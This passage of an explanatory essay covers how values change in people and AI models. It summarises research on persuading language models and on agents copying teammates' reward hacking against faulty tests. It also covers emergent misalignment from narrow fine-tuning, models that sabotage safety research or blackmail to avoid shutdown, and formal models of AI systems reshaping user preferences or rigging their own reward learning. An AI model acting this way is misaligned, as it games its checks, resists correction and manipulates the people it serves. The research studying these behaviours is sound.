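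| Elsa's jazz | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | May pass | Fails |
| Home town | Fails | Fails | No earlier view | Passes | Passes | Not reasoning |
| Omitted fact | Passes | Fails | Fails | Until he finds out | Depends on the fact | Depends on the setting |

No column gives the expected answer in all four of the clearer cases. Counting failures doesn't work either, because the home town and the omitted fact each fail two tests outright. The main difference between them seems to be that the woman chose what the man would hear in order to change his mind, while nobody arranged the child's surroundings to produce the attachment. The same love of home looks much more suspect when a government stirs it up to win support for a war. But Daniel's friend also chose what he heard, and probably hoped he would like it. She did so openly and he could easily have said no, which suggests that self-direction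 matters most when somebody is trying to cause a particular change.

### AI systems that change values or keep them fixed

Ammann warns that AI systems could go wrong in two ways, by causing illegitimate changes of values and by preventing legitimate ones.

Finley's recommendation algorithm predicts what Finley will watch, but it also uses those predictions to choose what Finley sees, and so affects what Finley comes to like. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar risk called "preference laundering", in which a system shifts a user's preferences towards its own objectives over a long period, then appears only to serve the user's wishes.

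It is hard to say whether such a system manipulates anyone, because it may have no intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests website designs and keeps those that hold people's attention. If a person had chosen the same designs for the same purpose, we might well call it manipulation. Tarsney avoids the question of intentions by looking only at the effects on people.

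Another answer is Michael Klenk's *indifference view*, on which manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal good reasons to the people they influence. *Rethinking Manipulation* illustrates this with Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. She would presumably switch to empty slogans if they worked better. An algorithm that selects for attention alone is indifferent in the same way, whether or not it has a mind. Their indifference is a good reason not to rely on either next time, but it doesn't show that a voter who accepted a sound argument has ended up with the wrong values.

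Lawmakers may not need to settle these disputes. Cass Sunstein (2025) proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that an approximate definition would be enough if it covered the kinds that governments ought to regulate.

Ammann's other warning draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of *value collapse*. When people express a value as a number, they attend to what the number measures and stop noticing the rest. A school that ranks students by grades may gradually lose sight of curiosity and wisdom. Once it stops looking for them, it no longer notices that grades leave them out. Ammann accepts that numbers help people compare results across very different subjects, and claims only that this narrowing tends to happen.

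AI systems could make it harder for people to revise what they value, by pursuing the stated criteria more effectively and in more areas of life. A manager who reads job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong things. A system that scores applications against the existing criteria would reject that candidate, and the firm would never learn of its mistake. If George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby and it considers only what he already likes, he is less likely to discover something he would have learned to love. Ammann argues that this can be a harm, partly because people have often been wrong about what matters and need room to change their minds. A commenter replied that we shouldn't want our ultimate values to change at all, and that Ammann is describing changes in instrumental values. Even if that is right, George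 loses a way of finding out what would serve his ultimate values.

Precautions against one of these dangers can increase the other. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) would require that people approve of how things went by the standards they end up with. They would also limit how far and how fast an AI system may shift people's preferences, compared with what would have happened without it. The limit is meant to catch systems that win approval by changing people. But Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this comparison is a poor guide when people's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. A strict limit could also hinder someone like Daniel. If he had asked an AI assistant to help him understand jazz, several weeks of good lessons might have exceeded the limit.

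## How context and example change what language models say and do

An AI assistant that taught Daniel about jazz could change during the lessons too. If he kept arguing that polka was better, it might start to agree with him and recommend polka records. Whether its values had changed would depend on what was different. Its *stated view* is what it says when asked. Its *behaviour* is what it does when given a task and some freedom, such as which concert it books. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers that developers set by training the model, and they determine how it responds to any text.

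### What a new conversation erases

We can write the chance that a model gives answer y to question x as p(y | x, c), where c is the *context*, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier conversation given to the model. The weights determine p. Daniel's arguments can change the answer because they change c, but they don't change p. When he opens a new conversation, c is empty again and every probability returns to what it was. People don't reset like this, so a woman who argues herself out of eating pork on Monday will still remember the argument on Tuesday.

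A shift can outlast the conversation if text produced during it is used later. Some assistants save notes and read them in later conversations, and agents that work in a team read one another's files. Developers may also train a later model on old conversations, which changes p itself. A curator who wants a lasting effect therefore has to influence the memory, the shared files or the training data.

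### Arguing with a model and giving it books to read

In some of the early work on moral persuasion of models, Huang and colleagues (2024) had one model try to change another's decisions about morally ambiguous scenarios. It often succeeded, depending on the models, the scenario and the length of the conversation.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared deliberate persuasion with ordinary reading by asking models the same question before and after each. To test persuasion, they paired models that disagreed about a moral dilemma or about whether to comply with a risky request, and had one try to persuade the other over ten rounds of conversation. To test reading, they gave models up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, with nobody arguing for it, and asked about issues such as gun control and abortion.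 They measured behaviour with tasks in which each available action implied a side, such as choosing a restaurant, where a model that speaks up for veganism may or may not pick the vegan one.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's answer or action changed. The persuader in these conversations relied on factual information.

| Model | Stated view after persuasion | Behaviour after persuasion | Stated view after reading | Behaviour after reading |
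|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

Persuasion changed what GPT-5 said much more often than what it did, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4. In both models, stated views changed in the first few rounds of conversation, but behaviour kept changing in later rounds. The type of appeal (to facts, values, empathy, social norms or admired supporters) affected how much stated views changed, but had no detectable effect on how much behaviour changed. Measuring only what a model says would therefore be a poor way to predict what it will do.

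Models' stated views generally moved towards the politics of the texts they read. Geng and colleagues then blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90 per cent of cases after reading conservative texts without the 200 most relevant sentences, the same rate as with the full text. This suggests that a book's general slant was enough to change the answers. The evidence is thin, though, because DeepSeek's rate fell from 16.7 to 6.7 per cent in the same test, and the method for picking relevant sentences only measured similarity of meaning. When models did their own web research, their stated views changed less than after reading, probably because they kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

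Persuasion and reading are hard to compare directly because the persuasion questions were about morality and safety, while the reading questions were about politics. Some changes also look more like caution than a loss of principle. Claude often refused the risky requests, and its refusals tended to convince its partner that they were harmful. Geng and colleagues asked their questions immediately afterwards, so they could not tell how long a shift would last if the conversation continued.

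Their behavioural tasks offered a choice that matched the disputed view. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) examined behaviour more broadly. It persuaded a small model to adopt a stance on a general issue, then observed how the model carried out web research. Persuaded and unpersuaded runs looked alike on most measures.

### What makes a model give way

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. An argument for an answer one or two points from the model's own moved it 30 to 50 per cent of the way to that answer, compared with only 7 to 24 per cent when the answer was at least four points away. This pattern mostly disappeared on a small set of factual questions, where one model did not move at all. A curator might overcome a model's resistance to distant answers by moving it in small steps, as someone could with the grant-maker,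 but Wang and Koch did not test that.

Wang and Koch also tried a version of the trick that Hall and colleagues played on people in a park, telling a model that it had previously given an answer it had not in fact preferred. GPT-4o switched to the false answer in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 29 per cent when the prompt said only that some people found that answer reasonable. The word "your" accounted for most of the effect. The trick worked much less well on newer models, and GPT-5.4 switched in 12 per cent of trials. Once a model had adopted the false answer, it mattered little how it had come to do so. When Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original answer, seven of the eight models still preferred the false one in 26 to 47 per cent of cases.

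In one test of group pressure, each model discussed a dilemma with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. The two less capable models steadily lost confidence as more copies disagreed with them. The five more capable models kept their position when two copies disagreed and one agreed. When all three disagreed, the more capable models gave up their original answer in 41.5 per cent of trials and the less capable ones in 91.5 per cent.

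How a story is told can matter as much as an argument. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 verdicts from four models on dilemmas rewritten in various ways without changing the underlying conflict. In 38 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial rewording but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. Most of the instability was in morally ambiguous cases, where people are most likely to want advice.

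Models are also vulnerable to selected observations. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments about news events into social media posts that hinted at a rumour without stating it. For instance, the posts mentioned hostages in a café and a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours. For one event, the full procedure of selecting, ordering and revising posts succeeded 77 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for a single model working from one prompt. The study tested beliefs about facts, but a curator could use the same method on any value that depends on such beliefs.

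Training a model to argue better may not protect it from being swayed. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) rewarded models for the quality of their moral arguments, with each model judging its own. This made the models more decisive but also easier to sway.

### Copying a teammate who cheats

A model can also pick up a behaviour from an example, without anyone arguing for it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied *reward hacking*, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

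Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, with labels showing what the system had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The label may have worked as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Merely telling lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. The teammate's code also showed agents how to pass, which seems to matter too. After an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

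Vaid then built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Where honest agents kept quiet, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents held cheating at 12 per cent. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated after reading one.

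The habit carried over to a new problem, but only within the same conversation. When the conversation continued, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. We would expect these results if the influence came from the context and the weights had not changed.

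Models also differed in how easily they were influenced. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The models that did cheat may have inferred from the record that the team really wanted the tests to pass, which would be a change in their beliefs but not necessarily in their concern for rules. Consistent with this, a note admitting that the test was faulty cut copying by the older GPT-4.1 from 86 to 44 per cent.

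### How narrow training spreads

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and this can make a change last. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the new model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, up from 0. For example, it sometimes said that humanity should submit to AI. Betley and colleagues call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

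What a model learns from training examples also depends on their context. In the original 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the request gave an innocent reason for writing it. One explanation is that training works somewhat like evidence about character. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but writing them for a class doesn't suggest that. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contrasts this explanation with the view that the spread is only a by-product of narrow training, which happens to disturb parts of the model that also control other behaviour.

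That paper traced the effects of four unrelated kinds of bad training data to the same small set of patterns in the model's internal activity, which existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to a model without that fine-tuning produced it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, linked similar patterns to web pages about villains and domination. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

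Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe this broad change as uneven across questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further training on harmless data led a model to pass general tests, but prompts that resembled the original training still brought out the bad behaviour. A developer who ran only the general tests would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

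Reward hacking can also spread through training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), trained models in coding environments with loopholes. The models learned to cheat and then also sabotaged safety research. A single line that reframed how the model should regard the cheating reduced this spread by 75 to 90 per cent. The habit carried over into quite different tasks through the models' weights, whereas Vaid's agents hardly passed it on to a fresh agent.

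Researchers disagree about whether examples in the context can produce the same spread without training. A referee noted in the published peer review file for Betley and colleagues' paper that examples in the context did not produce it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a later paper reporting that they can.

### Training models on stories

If narrow examples can bring out a bad character in a model, stories might instil a good one, or a bad one that no one notices. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on thousands of short stories about human characters. In one experiment, 100 of the 6,000 stories featured a helpful person who began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After fine-tuning on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite.

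Another experiment used stories that implied a trait without stating it. Characters gave good advice about spreadsheets, while their body language suggested that they enjoyed or disliked the work. The model then chose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66 per cent of the time after stories suggesting enjoyment, 43 per cent after neutral stories and 16 per cent after stories suggesting dislike. The preference spread to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned. This is close to the test proposed earlier for people, that a new value should show up on issues nobody raised.

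The models picked up more from characters who resembled them. When helpful characters had one quirk and dismissive characters had another, the model showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10 per cent. A similar bias affected moral priorities. Some characters argued for protecting future generations and others for helping people alive today, and the researchers varied only which side wore sweatshirts or carried cups from elite universities. GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to 55 per cent of open questions when the elite characters favoured future generations and 21 per cent when they favoured people alive today. On a second measure, choosing between charities, the model's answers changed a lot after training on the stories even when the researchers assigned universities at random, so something other than the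 choice of characters also mattered.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used stories and documents to improve Anthropic's models. Their main test places a model in a fictional company where it can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an employee. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In other runs, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results.

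Language models seem to learn more from reasons than from examples of good conduct alone. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of cases in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training cases also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and generalised better.

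The timing of training may matter too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added first-person reflections on values to the texts from which a model first learns language. The reflections shifted the model's value priorities when they were added from the start of training, but not when they were added only near the end. Kutasov and colleagues changed behaviour with documents used later in training, so the two results may concern different things. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since document training did not protect models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

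People who write training documents select what a model observes on a large scale. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) generated texts in which an AI faces a dilemma and acts well or badly, and suggests that the ordinary amount of writing about AI in training data already affects how models behave. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used about 2,200 documents to associate being a helpful AI with compassion for animals. The documents never said that anyone should care about animals, but they consistently showed considerate treatment leading to better results, such as greater efficiency. A reader who knew how the researchers had designed the documents would discount that pattern, but ordinary fine-tuning has no step that does so.

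### When the scenario is artificial

A person who learns that a simulation was inaccurate should drop what she thought she had learned from it, though an aversion may remain. We can also ask how a model responds when it suspects a scenario is artificial. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. When they gave the AI in a similar test a name other than Claude, it misbehaved considerably more. A model's behavior in an obvious test may therefore show which story it thinks it is in, and be weaker evidence of how it would treat a real employee.

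Training on the stories about well-behaved AIs changed models' behaviour even though the stories were plainly fictional. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the example text more probable, whether or not the model would call the text true. In that respect it is more like conditioning than like presenting evidence. But what the model takes an example to mean can still change what it learns. In the security class experiment, the apparent purpose of the examples affected how far their influence spread, and *Knowingly Wrong* reports that training models against their own beliefs can itself induce misalignment. These experiments did not include the most direct test, which would be to train two copies of a model on identical scenarios and convince only one of them that the scenarios were real.

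### A model that proposes its own changes

Campolo, who argues that enough knowledge would lead any conscious agent to act morally, proposed in 2026 that a model should help choose its own values. Developers would start with a model that had little or no training in ethics and teach it to reason about other subjects. They would then ask it to make the best case that some things matter and the best case that value is a human invention, compare the two, and decide how to act. The model would suggest a change to itself that reflected both its conclusion and any doubts about its reasoning. If the change seemed sensible, the developers would make it, then repeat the process until further changes made little difference.

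Campolo tried the reasoning step on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had already had a lot of moral training. The model concluded that suffering is bad and flourishing is good, and wrote a long set of instructions for later conversations. These were mostly about how to reason, because the model thought any fixed conclusion might be wrong. When asked about better options, it answered that such instructions can't change a model's weights and that changes to training would do more.

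The result doesn't show that a model without moral training would agree. Campolo reports similar answers from versions with safety training removed, but those models had still been trained on a lot of human moral writing. The prompt also told Claude to play an unbiased, nearly omniscient observer, so it may have written what such a character would say. Campolo acknowledges that a model might go back and forth depending on the wording. If so, whoever writes the prompt influences where the process ends, and so does the developer who decides which changes are sensible.

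### Changed values, role-play or deference

Deference to the user probably explains part of why models change their answers in arguments. *Story Imprinting* found that Kimi-K2.6 sometimes withdrew safe advice after an insult even without the sabotage stories, apparently because it took the insult as a rejection of the advice. But GPT-4o adopted a planted answer 91 per cent of the time when Wang and Koch attributed it to GPT-4o itself, compared with 44 per cent when they attributed it to the user, so consistency with what it had supposedly said mattered more than pleasing the user. Deference also doesn't explain why a model would secretly sabotage a rude user who had asked for good advice.

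Role-play explains more of the training results. In *Story Imprinting*, a model that normally showed the helpful characters' quirk switched to the dismissive characters' quirk when instructed to be dismissive. Training had taught the model both quirks, and the context determined which one it showed. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after constitution training, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This suggests that training had not simply replaced one set of values with another.

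Still, a preference that spreads from spreadsheets to logic puzzles, without any instruction to play a part, looks much like a value. If a model plays the same character in nearly every conversation, it will choose as an agent with that character's values would, and the difference between playing the role and holding the values will matter mainly when something makes the model drop the role. Researchers could look for such cases by giving a retrained model new names, new tasks and users with opposing views, always in a fresh conversation. They can also give exact copies of one agent to different curators and compare the results, which is impossible with people. The experiment with the university sweatshirts came close to this, and the copies ended up with different moral priorities.

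## What a formal model of moral reasoning must represent

If two copies of an agent end up with different values after meeting different curators, we know the curators made a difference. To explain how, or to predict another curator's effect, we need a model of how the agent comes to care about things. Conditionalisation and expected utility supply part of that model, but they cannot represent an argument that contains no new fact, or a man's disgust at a sauce he knows to be harmless.

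### Eight requirements

A model that lacks any item on this list gets at least one ordinary case wrong.

1. Values must be separate from beliefs. You stop going to Main Street when the coffee bar closes, and if the model contains only your wish to go there, your values seem to have changed.
2. The model must include the process that selected each observation. Otherwise a film made from the only five clips in existence has the same effect as one made from the best five of forty.
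3. Reasoning must take time, and its steps must come in some order. An agent that has already drawn every conclusion can't change its mind when a friend compares a pig with a dog.
4. Attention must be able to vary. The man who watched a film of somebody breaking a leg preferred road safety to the library until the next morning, though he had learned nothing and forgotten nothing.
5. An experience must be able to do more than supply a proposition. Seligman knew that the sauce béarnaise had not made him ill, and he still couldn't stand it.
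6. The agent must be able to judge its own reasoning. A judge may put off a sentence until morning because she doesn't trust herself at midnight, which makes no sense if she has no opinion of her own judgement.
7. Other agents must have power over what reaches the agent. A curator whose film fails may try an argument next week, and an agent that treats films like the weather won't expect this.
8. There must be a standard for calling a change good or bad. Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz, and a record of their tastes before and after looks the same for weeks of listening as for a cult.

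Existing models each cover a few of these, usually because their builders had a narrower problem in mind.

### When an AI system can change its user

The usual model of an agent acting over time is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A fixed *reward function* gives each step a score, and the agent looks for a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that has the highest expected total score.

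Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* describes an AI system that acts on behalf of a person, and it has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, where a cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person rates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
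- A, the actions open to the AI system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person move to states s′ and θ′ after action a;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person would give a step while in cognitive state θ.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in a natural state, in which he rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them puts him in an influenced state, in which he rates seeing more at 100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Suppose he rates doing nothing at 0 in either state, and the system plans for three steps. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, his ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and if it leaves him alone, they add up to 0. A system that maximises the total will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected at the start.

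With only two steps the total would be 0 either way, so influence gives a higher total only when there are at least three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, where the system can move the person permanently from one to the other. If the best average score after the move is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead and scores each step by the person's rating at that step will always make the move.

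Limiting a system to planning one step ahead removes some kinds of influence, because the system can no longer carry out plans that take several steps or produce delayed rewards. But it can encourage other kinds. Clickbait gets a user's attention now and loses their trust later, and a system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

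### Eight ways to score the same history

Bob's view of what the system should do depends on which of his two cognitive states he is in, so someone has to decide which state's ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, each a different notion of what it means for the system to serve Bob. The table applies them to the three-step example, with Bob starting in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the system does to Bob | Main fault |
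|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Shows conspiracies every time, scoring 100 | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | Shows them every time, scoring 300 | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start, applied to every step | Leaves him alone | Whatever he started with stays in charge |
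| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had at each moment without the system | Leaves him alone | He can't improve on his natural course, and influence is still possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Often nothing useful is allowed |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | It allows clickbait and rules out useful plans |
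| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the designer declares correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose the state |
| ParetoUD | Those of every possible Bob | Leaves him alone | Often only inaction is allowed |

Six of the eight objectives can leave Bob alone, which seems right if he doesn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he does, the initial-reward objective makes the system feed him conspiracies at every step. If he recovered by chance, the system would ignore his new wishes and draw him back in. Retraining it on his latest opinions wouldn't necessarily help, because by then he would ask for more of the same. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted in the first week might keep encouraging the habits of thought he sought therapy to break.

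A system that ignores a person's later preferences can still change them. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI system that counts only this ambition talks him into becoming one. He then hates the life, rating each step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him. Natural shifts reward goes wrong in the same way, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it.

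ParetoUD, short for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability", gives every possible version of the person a veto. A policy is acceptable only if each version rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. The system picks an acceptable policy for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Natural Bob vetoes every conspiracy, so the system does nothing. The veto would also stop an AI tutor if some version of the pupil preferred to be left alone.

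These objectives matter because developers already use approximations to them. Recommendation systems that add up clicks roughly follow real-time reward, since each click records what the user wanted at that moment. Chatbot developers commonly train models on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles final reward. A model can earn a good rating by giving a good answer, but also by flattering the rater or hiding information. These similarities explain why such systems might influence people even though nobody asked them to.

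None of the eight objectives could work for every story, because the same numbers can describe very different stories. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and then loves. We could keep every state, probability and score from the conspiracy example, yet most people would now approve of the influence. The model's five parts therefore leave out whatever distinguishes the two cases.

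Two features of the model make it harder to represent the difference. First, θ combines beliefs with preferences. If Bob has come to believe that his doctor is poisoning him, his belief needs correcting, but his values may not have changed. Second, the reward functions score transitions between states of the world, but not between cognitive states. Bob can rate a video at −100, but he has no direct way to object to becoming someone who would enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding ratings of cognitive transitions, which would let the model represent a person's views about how their own preferences change.

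### An agent that chooses whom to ask

An AI system that is still learning what to value can manipulate its own learning process, as well as change somebody else's values. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while trying to score well on it. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and permanently adopts the answer.

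In the grid version of the example, a robot takes the place of the child. Some money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north of the robot, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Each move reduces the robot's reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the robot treats the two careers as equally likely to be the right one.

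A *learning process* is a rule that gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *riggable* if the agent's policy affects which reward function the agent should expect to end up with. Suppose the mother always says "banker", the father always says "doctor", and the robot knows this. It can then choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. Bankers score more, so it walks to the mother, asks her, and walks back to take the money, earning 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight there. The detour is wasteful by both a banker's and a doctor's standards, and the robot makes it only so that the learning process assigns it the banker's reward function.

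When both parents would say "doctor", the robot does something worse by avoiding the question. While it is undecided, the money is worth half of 10 to it, so it goes north and expects to score 4.9. By the doctor's standard, which it knows it would have adopted had it asked, it scores −0.1. People do the same when they put off a conversation because they can guess where it would lead.

At the other extreme, a learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent only discovers facts that already settle which reward function is right. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

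P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The robot's process meets this condition if its parents always agree and it doesn't know what they agree on. Both parents will then give the same answer, so the robot's values don't depend on which one it asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that evidence can't raise credence on average. An agent that is only learning facts can't expect to push its conclusion in a chosen direction. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent. The robot then has an even chance of becoming a banker whichever parent it asks, so it asks the father, who is closer. If the mother's answer is what should count, this robot's true score averages 2.45, while a robot that listens only to the mother averages 5.0.

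Armstrong and colleagues also describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays, and normally it would want that colour to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that makes it want the other colour to win. The button leaves the chance that it will want white to win at one half, but the agent presses it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The hormone test likewise helped its curator without changing the grant-maker's average credence.

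We can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope during the next hour, it can write one itself. We could instead tell it to maximise whatever they would have written had we never switched it on, and then its own note is no evidence of what that would have been. With the same method, the robot in the grid goes to the mother, or straight to the money when it already knows what she would say.

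Armstrong and colleagues observe that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. For a robot that learns by asking a parent, this includes exactly what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. An uninfluenceable process can still produce bad values. A robot that finds out what its mother wants and does the opposite is uninfluenceable, and so is one that never learns anything.

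A deeper worry about moral questions is that the facts may not exist yet. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a forum post with an earlier version of the definition, thought that people already have narrow values, such as having a nice time now, but that their preferences about the long-run future of the universe might form only at the end of a process of reflection. Another commenter replied that these preferences are already implicit in how a person's brain works, since otherwise the person would have no reason to care what the reflection concludes. If the first commenter is right, no environment μ contains the grant-maker's final view about pigs, so an uninfluenceable process would have nothing to learn.

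### Preferences that follow what the agent notices

Bob's ratings change when he sees a conspiracy theory, but the model doesn't explain why. Dietrich and List's theory of *reason-based preferences* offers one mechanism. Every option has many properties, and at any time only some of them motivate the agent. The agent compares two options by looking at the motivating properties of each. If M is the set of properties that currently motivate it, then

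x is at least as good as y exactly when {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}.

The relation ≥ ranks bundles of properties, and it never changes. Preferences change because M does.

Suppose a diner is choosing between pork, which is tasty and comes from a caged animal, and lentils, which are cheap. His fixed ranking puts "tasty" above "cheap", and "cheap" above "tasty and from a caged animal". He orders the pork when only taste and price motivate him, but switches to the lentils once the cage motivates him too. He may have known about cages all along, so a curator could change which dish he picks by getting him to think about them at dinner, without telling him anything new.

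The theory makes testable claims. Two options with the same motivating properties must be equally good to the agent. If a new property starts to motivate the agent but neither option has it, the agent's preference between them must stay the same. If an hour in a headset makes pigs' confinement matter to the grant-maker, her choice between two hospitals shouldn't change. If it does, the headset has probably changed her mood in a way the theory leaves out.

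However, the theory doesn't explain how a property comes to motivate someone, or whether it will still do so tomorrow. It represents the man who cared about road safety for an afternoon and the convert who gives up pork for life in the same way, by adding one property to M. As with Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes, a theorist can always explain a choice away by inventing something, in this case another property, so we must settle the list of properties beforehand.

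### Learning whom to care about

A child who watches adults make hard choices learns something about what those adults value, and may end up with similar values. *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models both stages. In the model, each person gives some weight to the welfare of others, and these weights follow a few principles, such as caring more about relatives or members of one's group. The child infers the weights from what people do.

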